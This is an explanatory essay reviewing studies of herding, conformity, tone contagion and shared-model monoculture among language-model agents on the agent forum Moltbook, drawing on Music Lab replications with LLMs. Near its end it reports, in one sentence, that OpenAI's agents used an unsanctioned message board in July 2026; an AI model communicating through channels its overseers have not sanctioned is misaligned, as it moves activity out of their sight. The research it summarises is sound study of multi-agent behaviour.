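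The post's advantage barely extends to the comments under it. The server returns at most 100 comments per request, so an agent that opens a thread with 113,000 comments sees fewer than one in a thousand. A clever variation on the post's joke is hard to find there, and if its author publishes it as a new post instead, it goes into the crowded list of newest posts.

When old posts stay in the hot feed, motifs that start late are hurt most, particularly if agents need several exposures to pick up a motif. A joke about the day's news can go stale before the old posts drop out. Posting in a small submolt helps little, because an agent on the default check-in looks mainly at sitewide lists. Votes may also favour posts that conform to a community's habits, but they have little effect on visibility if even a popular new post can't reach the hot feed.

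High volume can make up for a lack of votes. In the week after 25 February, 53% of posts in m/general were about crypto, so a list of its 15 newest posts would have contained about eight crypto posts. An agent could see the same template at every check-in, even though each copy dropped off the list within a minute.

A rare motif can also survive on the newest list if agents reuse it often enough. Suppose 10,000 agents each load the list every half hour, at scattered times, and each post stays on it for 41 seconds. About 230 agents will see each post. If on average one of them writes a new post with the same motif, the motif survives without reaching the hot feed.

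## Do agents favour what is already popular?

A ranked feed keeps a popular post popular by putting it in front of more agents. Agents may also prefer posts that others have already upvoted, which would add to the effect. Vote totals can't show whether they do, because most agents might have liked a heavily upvoted post anyway. Researchers can test for this preference by giving some posts extra votes at random, or by starting the same contest several times from zero and checking whether the same entries win. Social scientists tried both methods with people long before agent forums existed.

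### Two experiments with people

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to a music website called the Music Lab. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", each of which started with no downloads. These visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

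These worlds differed from one another more than random halves of the group that saw no counts did, which indicates that the counts affected what people downloaded. Downloads were also spread more unequally across songs in all eight worlds than in that group. The songs that did best without counts rarely did badly in these worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere in the ranking. Both the differences between worlds and the inequality were greater in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid.

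In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the songs' download ranking and showed it to new visitors. Most songs then moved towards the popularity the false ranking gave them, although the most appealing ones eventually recovered.

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) instead used random votes in a five-month experiment that covered 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit. Some comments started with an artificial upvote and some with a downvote. An artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment, according to MIT News, and it raised final scores by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other readers responded by upvoting the comment, and the two reactions cancelled out.

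The effect also depended on the subject. Upvotes led to more upvotes on comments about politics, culture and business, but not on those about economics or IT. Artificial upvotes and downvotes both led more people to vote. However, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports little sign that they drew in a different sort of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their judgement.

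### The Music Lab with AI agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs with the AI music service Suno, so that the models were unlikely to know them from training, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a short persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It took one turn:

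1. The agent read the list of 48 titles and picked four.
2. It read the lyrics of those four songs and answered yes or no to recommending each one.
3. The software added one to the count of every song it had recommended, and the next agent took its turn.

For each model, Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 worlds under three conditions.

| Condition | Worlds | Agents in each | Counts shown | Order of titles |
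|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | No | Random for each agent |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Yes | Random for each agent |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Yes | Most recommended first |

That makes 168,480 agents in total. They were simpler than agents on Moltbook, since they had no memory, never exchanged messages and acted only once. The counts could influence them both when they chose which songs to open and when they decided whether to recommend them. A song that no agent opened could not gain a recommendation, however good its lyrics were.

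The study's two main measures both start from a song's market share, which is its fraction of all the recommendations in a world. Divergence measures how far an influence world ended up from the independent world:

> D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

pᵢ is song i's share in the influence world, qᵢ is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all 48 songs. The researchers added half a recommendation to every count before computing the shares, because the formula fails if any qᵢ is zero. D is zero if the two worlds match. With only two songs, an even split in the independent world and a 90–10 split in the influence world would give a D of about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

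A world can diverge in the same way every time, for example if counts always help the song that was already the favourite. The second measure, unpredictability, therefore compares the influence worlds with one another:

> U = the average of |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)| over all 48 songs and all 28 pairs of worlds j and k

Unpredictability is high if different songs become the most popular in different worlds. For a baseline, the researchers repeatedly split the independent world into two random halves and compared them.

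### How strongly the agents herded

All 13 models diverged from their independent worlds under both weak and strong influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as much as people did in the original human data under weak influence, and about four times as much under strong influence, where the list was ranked. The ratio is smaller under strong influence because people reacted much more to ranking than the models did. Ranking increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models, by roughly 65% on average, while these figures imply that it multiplied human divergence by three or four.

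Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, herded less than the others. The non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

General ability, rather than written reasoning, may explain why the reasoning models diverged less. They scored much higher on a general index of ability, and divergence fell as that score rose. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model with a modest score, diverged more than some of the non-reasoning models. Popularity also came up in every log of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so models that reason about a choice don't necessarily ignore it.

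Under strong influence, average unpredictability (U) was 0.0239, compared with 0.0028 for the random halves. Multiplying U by 24 gives the share of recommendations that would have to move to other songs to make two worlds match. That share is 57% for two typical strong-influence worlds and 7% for two independent halves. Under weak influence, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people, but under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people.

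The main pattern held after two changes to the set-up. Making the non-reasoning models' outputs less random did not reduce herding. Letting every agent open 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75, but every model remained more unpredictable than any independent population.

### The weight of the first 30 agents

The worlds began identically, so the differences between them had to come from chance events that later agents amplified. Hashemi and colleagues therefore checked how well the choices of the first 30 agents in a world predicted those of later agents, and compared this with how well the independent world predicted the result. The table gives both as correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

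| Population | Independent world, weak | Independent world, strong | First 30, weak | First 30, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average) | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.998 |

Gemma 3 4B is the most extreme case. Under strong influence, its later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, even though that ranking was only weakly related to the choices its agents made on their own.

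For GPT-5, the first 30 agents' choices are weaker evidence of herding because those agents shared a base model with all later ones. Their choices would have predicted later ones to some extent even without any counts. In the independent worlds, where agents could not see what others had picked, their recommendations were still concentrated on a few favourites, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.446, compared with 0.187 for people's downloads. Early choices are the strongest evidence of herding where they predict the outcome much better than the independent world does. That gap averaged 0.60 for the non-reasoning models under strong influence and 0.19 for the reasoning models.

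### Do false favourites fade?

An early lead matters less if later participants correct it. To test for this, Hashemi and colleagues split the recommendations in each influence world into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half's song ranking with the independent ranking. If the later half matches more closely, later participants are correcting early leads.

People moved towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Their average correlation with it rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second under weak influence, and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

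A slow correction may not show up in a world of only 720 agents. Models such as GPT-5 also stayed fairly close to their independent choices throughout, so they had less to correct. The result is more worrying for the models that moved furthest from those choices, because they had plenty to correct.

A broader weakness of the comparison with people is that the two groups did different tasks. People listened to songs, sampled as many as they liked and downloaded some to keep. Agents read lyrics, opened exactly four songs and made recommendations. Under weak influence, people also saw a grid, while agents saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human data as a rough benchmark, and say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out the design as the cause of the difference. Comparisons among the 13 models don't have this problem.

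### Popularity or place in the list?

Under strong influence, a popular song had a high count and appeared near the top of the list, so agents might have picked it only because they read it early. Hashemi and colleagues checked for this in the independent worlds, where the order was random, and found that most models chose almost evenly from all 48 positions. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for songs near the top, much weaker than people's.

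In experiments with simulated news feeds, however, agents favoured items near the top of the feed. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, summarise one that they modelled on Moltbook, in which agents browsed 48 items in random order and endorsed the ones they chose. The agents picked almost exclusively from the first few positions, and items further down went unselected even with many visible likes. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 70% of agents' likes, comments and other responses went to the first three positions.

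The tasks may explain the disagreement. Choosing exactly four titles to suit a stated taste in music requires some comparison across the whole list, while an agent that only has to find something to endorse in a feed can stop at the first suitable item. A check-in on Moltbook is closer to the second task, although its lists of 10 or 15 posts are much shorter than 48 items. If agents there also favour the top of a list, the posts that stayed at the top of the hot feed for weeks had an advantage even over other posts on the same short list.

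Under weak influence, the counts alone made every model diverge. Position can't explain this result because each agent saw the titles in a different random order. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing the ranked condition directly by putting the least popular songs first. Agents that respond to counts would then choose from the bottom of the list, where the most popular songs would be.

The experiments also disagree on whether higher counts have a larger effect. Pierucci and colleagues found that an item near the top did better if it had any likes at all, but that more likes made no consistent difference. If the same is true on Moltbook, where *Form Without Function* found a median of zero upvotes per post, a post's first upvote could matter more than later ones.

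*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a much stronger response to large counts. Peng and colleagues simulated the Chinese social network Weibo with 558 agents, all running on the same small Qwen model. The odds that an agent would like or share a post rose about a hundredfold for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of its previous likes and shares. But the researchers let the counts build up naturally. Because the agents shared a base model, a post that appealed to one probably appealed to others, so popular posts would have kept collecting likes even if no agent had looked at the counts.

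Peng and colleagues did vary what the prompt told agents about normal behaviour, so the evidence of cause and effect is better there. When the prompt didn't describe what was normal, reposts made up less than 2% of the agents' likes, reposts and quotes. When it described reposting as the usual way to share, the share of reposts rose to between 62% and 83%, depending on how many posts the agents saw. One sentence in a shared prompt can therefore make many agents respond in the same way, whatever the counts are.

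### A small effect on wording

Forum agents also write posts, and a preference for popular posts doesn't necessarily change how they write. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) used a simulated forum to test whether it does. They fixed their methods and main questions before looking at the results, which makes it harder to pick out a chance finding afterwards.

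In each of the 448 trials, 12 agents with different personas discussed a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-generated content, over six rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a post of at most 180 characters, stated its position and voted on up to five posts by others. Half of the trials were split into two groups. In one group, agents saw only the topic. In the other, they also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. The other half of the trials added hostile accounts that pushed one side.

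Usman and Williamson then measured how similar the 12 final posts were in wording. They used TF-IDF cosine similarity, which compares the words in two posts and gives more weight to words that few of the other posts contain. The score runs from 0 for posts with no words in common to 1 for posts that use the same words in the same proportions. With the ranked feed, average similarity rose by 0.008 among four small models and by 0.011 among three somewhat larger ones. Both increases were too consistent to be chance, and they appeared for all four topics. Similarity fell slightly for only one of the seven models, Gemma 4 E4B.

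Opinions did not shift as consistently. Among the small models, the feed reduced the share of agents that stayed on their original side by 3.9 percentage points, but most of that drop came from one model, Qwen 3.5 4B. Among the larger models, the drop was 1 point, which could easily be chance. So the agents' vocabulary became slightly more similar, but their opinions did not generally converge.

The design can't show whether the ranking contributed to the effect. Agents in the first group saw no posts by others, while those in the second saw the five most liked. Perhaps any five posts would have had the same effect. Usman and Williamson recommend adding a group that sees posts in an unranked feed.

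In half of the trials with hostile accounts, a single account posted the hostile messages, and in the other half four accounts did. In both cases, each ordinary agent saw exactly one hostile post per round. Four accounts were not reliably more persuasive than one. An operator with dozens of accounts may still have more influence, but this result suggests that the extra influence would come from filling more of the feed rather than from the number of accounts.

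An earlier, exploratory stage of the project showed how counts of motifs can be wrong. A keyword search for a false claim found no agents repeating it, although some had closely restated it in other words. A measure based on embedding similarity detected restatements but confused agents that supported the claim with agents that rejected it.

### How both results can be true

Hashemi and colleagues found that other agents' choices had a large effect, while Usman and Williamson found that other agents' posts had a tiny effect. The two studies measured different things. In the song experiment, agents chose from a fixed list, so two agents that followed the crowd made the same choice. In the discussion experiment, agents wrote new text, so an agent could like the most popular post, agree with it and still express the idea in its own words.

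The song experiment also gave early leads much longer to grow, because up to 719 agents could see and add to the same running totals. The discussions had only 12 agents, and the feed showed only posts from the previous round, so no post could build a lead over the whole trial. The agents in the comparison group also had a lot in common already, since they ran on the same model and wrote about the same topic, so the feed had less room to make agents more alike.

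An average over a whole group can also hide real copying. Twelve posts form 66 pairs. If one agent copied enough of another's post to raise that pair's similarity by 0.54, and the other 65 pairs stayed the same, the group's average would rise by 0.008. A slight drift in everyone's vocabulary could produce the same increase, but that is a very different outcome for the spread of a motif.

Agents may also follow others mainly when they might have chosen the popular option themselves. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested this with newer models. Each model first filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it normally used. It then chose from options that included its most frequent word and an alternative, after being told that other participants had all picked the alternative. The table shows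 how much more often the models chose the alternative when told that ten participants had picked it.

| Alternative word | Increase in how often models chose it |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often used | 49 percentage points |
| Never used by the model, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| Never used, moderately close | 24 points |
| Never used, far in meaning | 0 points |

The crowd strongly affected choices between plausible words but had no effect on words that would have changed the meaning of the sentence. Five participants had almost as much effect as ten. All the songs in the Music Lab experiment were plausible choices, because no song was the right answer. By contrast, a persona with a firm opinion on political advertising has more reason to resist the opposite view.

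On Moltbook, upvoting a post, picking one to answer and choosing between familiar post formats resemble the song task, while writing the text of a post resembles the discussion task. These experiments therefore suggest that agents would herd more in what they upvote, which posts they answer and which formats they use than in their vocabulary. They also suggest that a motif would spread more easily if it is close to something the agents already tend to write. That would make it harder to tell whether agents picked up a motif from each other or produced it because they share a base model.

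### Mixed populations and untested models

Each world in the song experiment ran on a single model, while the owners of agents on Moltbook can choose any model. It is unclear whether mixing models would weaken the herding. A song that gained an early lead among agents on one model might lose it when agents with other preferences arrived. But agents may respond differently to other models than to their own.

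Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested the second possibility with pairs of agents. One agent classified a text, for example as sarcastic or literal, then saw another agent's opposite answer with an explanation and classified the text again. The second answer often shifted strongly towards the other agent's view. Gemma 3 27B was the model that others swayed most, even though it gave the same answer in all ten independent attempts for 99.95% of the texts in the sarcasm test.

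The effect of mixing models depended on the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 17% to 79% less responsive to other models than to a copy of itself, depending on the task, while Llama 3.3 70B was 13% to 27% more responsive to others. The single-model worlds could therefore overstate or understate herding on a mixed forum. These agents saw one opposing argument rather than a running count of votes, so the percentages don't apply directly to herding.

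The models in the song experiment are no longer the latest, but some, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were available when Moltbook opened, so the results are most relevant to the forum's first months. Hashemi and colleagues expect more capable models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but say that harder tasks or social pressure could increase herding.

Tests on newer models are limited to simpler forms of influence. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, and all six followed the crowd to some extent. With ten participants, the shift towards another word the model often used ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But each trial was a separate question with invented participants, so no early lead could build up. None of the six was tested in the song experiment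 or the peer-voting test, and none of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

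## Do agents change what they write after reading others or winning votes?

In laboratory experiments, agents followed the crowd when they chose among fixed options, but seeing popular posts barely changed their wording. Two studies of Moltbook's first weeks reached opposite conclusions about whether agents change what they write. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents posted more after a popular post, drifted away from their self-descriptions and settled on community formats. It also found that hostile comments were more common in threads that had started with hostility. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports that agents ignored both votes and the agents they interacted with.

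The two datasets overlap only in part. Feng and colleagues merged ten public collections covering 27 January to 28 February, with 1.04 million posts and 3.16 million comments by 148,335 agents. Li and colleagues stopped at 8 February, with 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents and 1.84 million comments, and they removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times. The end date matters because on 9 February agents published 356,389 posts that minted tokens under a protocol called mbc-20. Such posts make up 57% of the MoltNet dataset.

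### After an agent's most popular post

Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. They treated a share above one half as a sign that the reward made the agent post more. Among roughly 45,000 agents with at least one upvoted post, the average share was about 60% for those with the most karma and about 35% for those with 5 karma. Below 5 karma, the figures were too erratic to interpret.

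Much of this difference would appear even if votes had no effect. If an agent has written n posts, and each is equally likely to be its most upvoted, the expected share after that post is

> (n − 1) ÷ 2n

This share is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten and almost 50% for one with a hundred. Agents with little karma have usually written little, so arithmetic alone makes their shares low.

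The arithmetic alone can't raise the share above 50%, so something else must explain the 60% at the top. Votes may have encouraged those agents. But Moltbook's hot feed also kept some early posts at the top for weeks, which made an agent's early posts more likely to become its most upvoted. Everything the agent wrote after such a post then counts as coming after a reward.

In a second test, Feng and colleagues measured the embedding similarity between agents' self-descriptions and their posts, for 9,214 agents with a self-description of at least 50 characters and at least three posts. The similarity averaged 0.345 before an agent's most upvoted post and 0.256 after it, and it fell for 71% of the agents. It was more likely to fall for agents whose top post had won more votes.

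However, agents also drift without a reward. Feng and colleagues studied agents active for at least a week and compared everything each had written so far with its self-description. The average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. Token minting could explain more of the drop, because a minting post is mainly a line of code and doesn't resemble any agent's self-description. An agent that wrote a popular introduction in January and minted tokens on 9 February would show strong drift however many votes it had won. Feng and colleagues do not mention excluding these posts.

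Regression to the mean is another possible cause. An unusually successful post often comes from an unusual period, after which the agent returns to normal. For example, a new agent might spend its first day writing about its own character, win its highest score that day, and then settle into writing about spreadsheets. Its posts before the successful one would all be about its character, while most of its later posts would be about spreadsheets. The later posts would therefore be less similar to its self-description, even if the votes had no effect on what it wrote.

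A comparison group would help separate these causes. For instance, the researchers could pick another post by the same agent from about the same time, treat it as if it were the most upvoted, and check whether similarity falls just as much after it. Without such a comparison, the drop from 0.345 to 0.256 shows that agents changed, but not that votes caused the change.

### Shuffled votes and random partners

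Li and colleagues did include a comparison of this kind. They divided each agent's posts into successive groups of ten and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. Then they checked whether the agent's next ten posts had moved towards the successful ones:

> net progress = change in distance from the low-scoring posts − change in distance from the high-scoring posts

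Distance here means difference in meaning, and a positive result means that the agent moved towards what had won votes. The next ten posts will usually be farther from both sets than the first ten were, because the first ten contain those sets. This is a form of regression to the mean, but it affects both distances in much the same way, so the subtraction largely cancels it out.

The researchers also shuffled the scores within each group of ten and repeated the calculation to see what chance alone would produce. The real and shuffled results were both centred on zero and overlapped almost completely. The same was true when they compared short sequences of words instead of meaning.

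Li and colleagues also tested whether commenting on someone else's post influenced what an agent wrote next. They checked whether the 20 posts the agent wrote after commenting were closer in meaning to that post than the 20 it wrote before. For comparison, they did the same with random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. There was again no visible difference.

Agents changed over time, but not in a common direction. Li and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts and found mostly modest shifts, which were smallest among the most active agents. Agents moved away from the site's average content as often as they moved towards it.

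The study found no lasting influencers either. Li and colleagues ranked agents each day by PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if other high-scoring agents comment on its posts. Fewer than ten agents stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day. Because the ranking is based on comments, it doesn't rule out a lasting influence from a few old posts that agents kept seeing in the hot feed.

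Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. They conclude that agents have no shared idea of who matters. But *Form Without Function* found a similar response rate for ordinary posts in the week after 5 February, so many of the questions may have gone unseen.

### How much the null results rule out

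Li and colleagues present their main results as graphs without numerical effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how large an effect they could have missed. Their tests also exclude most agents. The average author in their data wrote about seven posts, but the voting test includes only agents with at least 20 posts, and the conversation test only those with at least 40. Since the most active agents changed least, the tests may mostly cover the agents least likely to respond to votes or to what they read.

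Votes may also have given agents little to learn from. More than half of Moltbook's posts had no upvotes, so the "high-scoring" and "low-scoring" posts in a group of ten could have had almost the same score. An agent can respond to its scores only if it sees them. The check-in file that Wilson and colleagues wrote has seven steps, and none of them is to compare how the agent's past posts have done.

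People may not respond much to simple rewards either. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to be humans or bots. Some awards praised the user's logic, sensitivity or integrity, and others came with a note that a lottery had picked the recipient. The awards encouraged users to communicate directly, but the researchers interpret the overall results as a sign that people may resist such simple manipulation.

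### How both studies can be right

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. If an agent wrote twice as many posts after a success but kept writing about the same things, Feng and colleagues' first test would detect the change, but Li and colleagues' tests would not, because they measure only content.

An agent can also move away from its self-description without moving towards the posts that won votes. For example, if it starts minting tokens, its posts may become less like both. The agent would then count as drifting in the first study and as ignoring feedback in the second.

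The time span matters too. Feng and colleagues measured hostility within single threads, where an agent usually has at least the message it is answering in its context window. Li and colleagues averaged similarity over 20 later posts, by which time the other post might have left the agent's context window. If an agent echoed that post strongly in its next post, raising similarity by 0.2, but not in the other 19, the average would rise by only 0.01. The test also leaves out the comment itself, where an echo is most likely.

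Li and colleagues' result on votes deserves more weight because they compared real scores with shuffled ones. It suggests that votes are unlikely to have a large, lasting effect on the content of busy agents' posts. Neither study rules out that agents briefly imitate what they have just read, which is enough for a motif to spread if other agents read what they write.

An agent can imitate others by copying their wording, copying a format because it wins votes, or taking on the tone of the thread it is answering. The evidence for each is quite different.

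### Copied wording

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 34.1% of the messages from Moltbook's first three and a half days were exact duplicates. The seven most repeated texts appeared 9,639 times in total. They included a stock comment that began "this hits different" and two versions of a cryptocurrency advertisement.

Holtz counted messages rather than accounts, so these duplicates are poor evidence that agents pick up phrases from what they read.

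Holtz also argues that agents repeated templates word for word and rarely adapted them. The evidence is that only 0.20% of random pairs of distinct messages had more than half of their combined vocabulary in common. But random pairs are a weak test, because even if 4.5% of the messages were variants of one template, both messages in a random pair would be variants only 0.2% of the time, so thousands of reworded copies could exist without changing the figure much.

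Comments seem to borrow few words from the posts above them. *Form Without Function* gives two figures for the average overlap, 0.69% and 3.2% of the combined vocabulary. This measure gives short comments low scores even when they borrow heavily, since a comment with ten different words, all taken from a post with 100 different words, would score only 10%. Still, a separate classifier found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of message pairs, so many comments were probably generic.

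A newly invented name is better evidence, because agents can't have learned it in training. The mbc-20 protocol originated on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues found 886 distinct posts discussing it in 90 submolts unrelated to crypto, 60 of which had no minting posts. About a third of the 886 posts were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", meaning blocks of code.

Some agents may have heard about the protocol from their owners, but many probably wrote about it because it had filled their feeds. This fits the evidence from the public wiki, where agents mostly reused whichever new label was already on the page they were editing. The complaints also show that an agent can pick up a topic without joining in the behaviour.

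### Formats that win votes

Feng and colleagues looked for shared formats in the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts. They used software to group each submolt's posts by similarity, producing 861 clusters in total. They then used a small OpenAI model to judge whether the ten most central posts in each cluster followed a format specific to that community, such as a required opening or a fixed order of fields. The model classified 406 clusters as following such a format, and 130 of the submolts had at least one of these clusters.

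The researchers checked the model against mbc-20 posts, whose format a simple program can recognise with certainty, and the two agreed almost perfectly. But these posts are the easiest case, because they all contain the same code. In other clusters, the ten central posts are by design among the most alike, and one prolific account could have written all of them. The researchers also showed the model only one community at a time, so it couldn't check whether other communities used the same format.

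More importantly, this test doesn't account for timing. Showing that agents copied a format would require finding accounts that began using it after they had probably seen it. Showing that votes were the reason would also require evidence that formats with many votes spread faster than equally visible ones with few. Shared instructions, similar base models or a single operator would fit the existing result equally well.

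Some evidence suggests that conforming posts earn more votes. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 348,212 posts with the average content of their submolts. After controlling for post length and several other factors, they found that a 0.1 increase in embedding similarity to that average typically went with a score about 3% higher (strictly, the score plus one). The measure captures meaning more than format, and a 3% difference would be hard for an agent to notice. They also found that agents that stayed a long time did not converge on their community's language.

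*The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes a stronger feedback loop, in which agreeable posts rise in the rankings and agents then shift further towards seeking approval. Li, Li and Zhou's comparison with shuffled votes does not support the second step. Of the three forms of imitation, copying a format because it wins votes has the weakest evidence.

### The tone of a thread

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) is the largest study of tone on Moltbook, covering 2,894,804 posts and 1,479,965 comments from 27 January to 6 May. The researchers used a classifier to label each text negative, neutral or positive, then compared every comment with the message it answered. The last row of the table shows the results with the reply labels shuffled.

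| Message being answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Negative, after shuffling | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

Ben chaabane and colleagues' table suggests that replies tend to match the tone of the messages they answer, whether positive or negative. Of the replies to positive messages, 45.1% were positive, compared with 26.6% of all comments. Negative messages had a smaller effect, raising the share of negative replies by ten percentage points and lowering the share of positive ones by about as much. The researchers conclude that agents neutralise negativity, because more than half of the replies to negative messages were neutral. But neutral replies were just as common after shuffling, so a negative message didn't make a neutral reply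 more likely.

Negative posts also received more comments, averaging 1.54 compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones. Automated minting posts probably lowered the neutral average, but they can't easily explain why positive posts didn't get more comments than neutral ones.

There was little sign that a negative mood spread from one day to the next. The average tone of posts had a correlation of 0.550 with the average tone of comments on the same day and 0.540 with that of comments on the next day. A slow trend in both posts and comments could make these figures similar, so they don't show whether one day's posts affect the next day's comments. But three days after the most negative tenth of days, the tone of posts had moved less than a tenth of the way back to its overall average.

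All of these results depend on the classifier. It agreed with human labels on 84% of 300 hand-checked texts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, which corrects for chance agreement. Three other classifiers agreed with the human labels on only 39% to 62% of the same texts. Random errors would make tone-matching look weaker than it is, but errors caused by a shared topic would exaggerate it. For example, the classifier could mark both a post about a security flaw and a calm technical answer as negative because both contain words like "attack" and "failure".

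Despite its title, the study compares agents with people only indirectly. Ben chaabane and colleagues relied on earlier research showing that negative content attracts attention and can spread among people, and didn't run the same analysis on a human network. Their data therefore can't show whether agents match tone more or less than people do.

Feng and colleagues studied a narrower kind of negativity, insults and other direct hostility, which they identified with a language model. Hostile comments made up 3.6% of comments under ordinary posts and 13.7% under hostile posts. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9% of the comments that followed were hostile too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. But most hostile comments got no reply, and the replies were mostly neutral.

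These figures alone don't prove contagion, because a provocative topic could make several agents hostile without any of them imitating another. The best evidence for contagion comes from *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which compared 200 pairs of simulated threads that differed only in whether the first replier was hostile. A hostile first reply made later agents with neutral instructions write more toxic text.

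## Why do agents that never met write the same things?

The same joke can turn up across a forum even if none of the agents who posted it had read another's version. In a large enough population, dozens of agents will make an unlikely joke by chance. If they share a base model, an instruction file or a piece of news, thousands can make it.

### How many agents would make the joke anyway?

Suppose that 37,000 agents each write one post in a round, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of joking about a lobster shedding its shell. The average number of jokes per round is

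> 37,000 × 0.001 = 37

If the agents write independently, the number will fall between about 25 and 49 in 95% of rounds.

The number of accounts that have made the joke at least once also keeps growing. After n rounds, it averages

> 37,000 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

This gives about 370 accounts after ten rounds and 3,500 after a hundred. On a chart, that growth could easily be mistaken for a joke catching on. If the forum is growing, the curve can even accelerate, as it would in a cascade. On a site that grows from 1,000 agents to 37,000 in a week, uses of the joke rise from one per round to 37, even though each agent's chance of making it stays the same.

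The one-in-a-thousand chance is invented, and the result depends on it. If a line in everyone's instructions raised the chance to one in twenty, the same agents would make about 1,850 lobster jokes in a single round. A common cause, such as that line, raises the chance for many agents at once.

### One model behind thousands of accounts

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy fields planted with one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gave the first formal model of the equivalent in software, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is the same for every customer. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available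 on its list.

The vendor's ranking is more accurate than a firm's own, and using it can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does. Yet Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, both firms can make worse hires on average when they both use it than when they both keep their own rankings. The firm that hires second has to take the next name on the shared list, instead of getting a fresh judgement of who is best from its own ranking.

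Two firms that never communicate can still make correlated choices if they use the same list. Similarly, agents that share a base model can write the same things without ever meeting. Suppose each agent posts once a round, and a model's most common joke appears in 1% of its posts. If all 37,000 agents run on that model, the joke appears about 370 times a round. If the agents are split evenly across ten models, each with a different joke, each joke appears only about 37 times.

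Moltbook's public data don't show which models its agents use, so nobody can do this calculation for the real site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a clearer case of a monoculture. OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, so all its readers came from one developer.

### Do different models have the same favourites?

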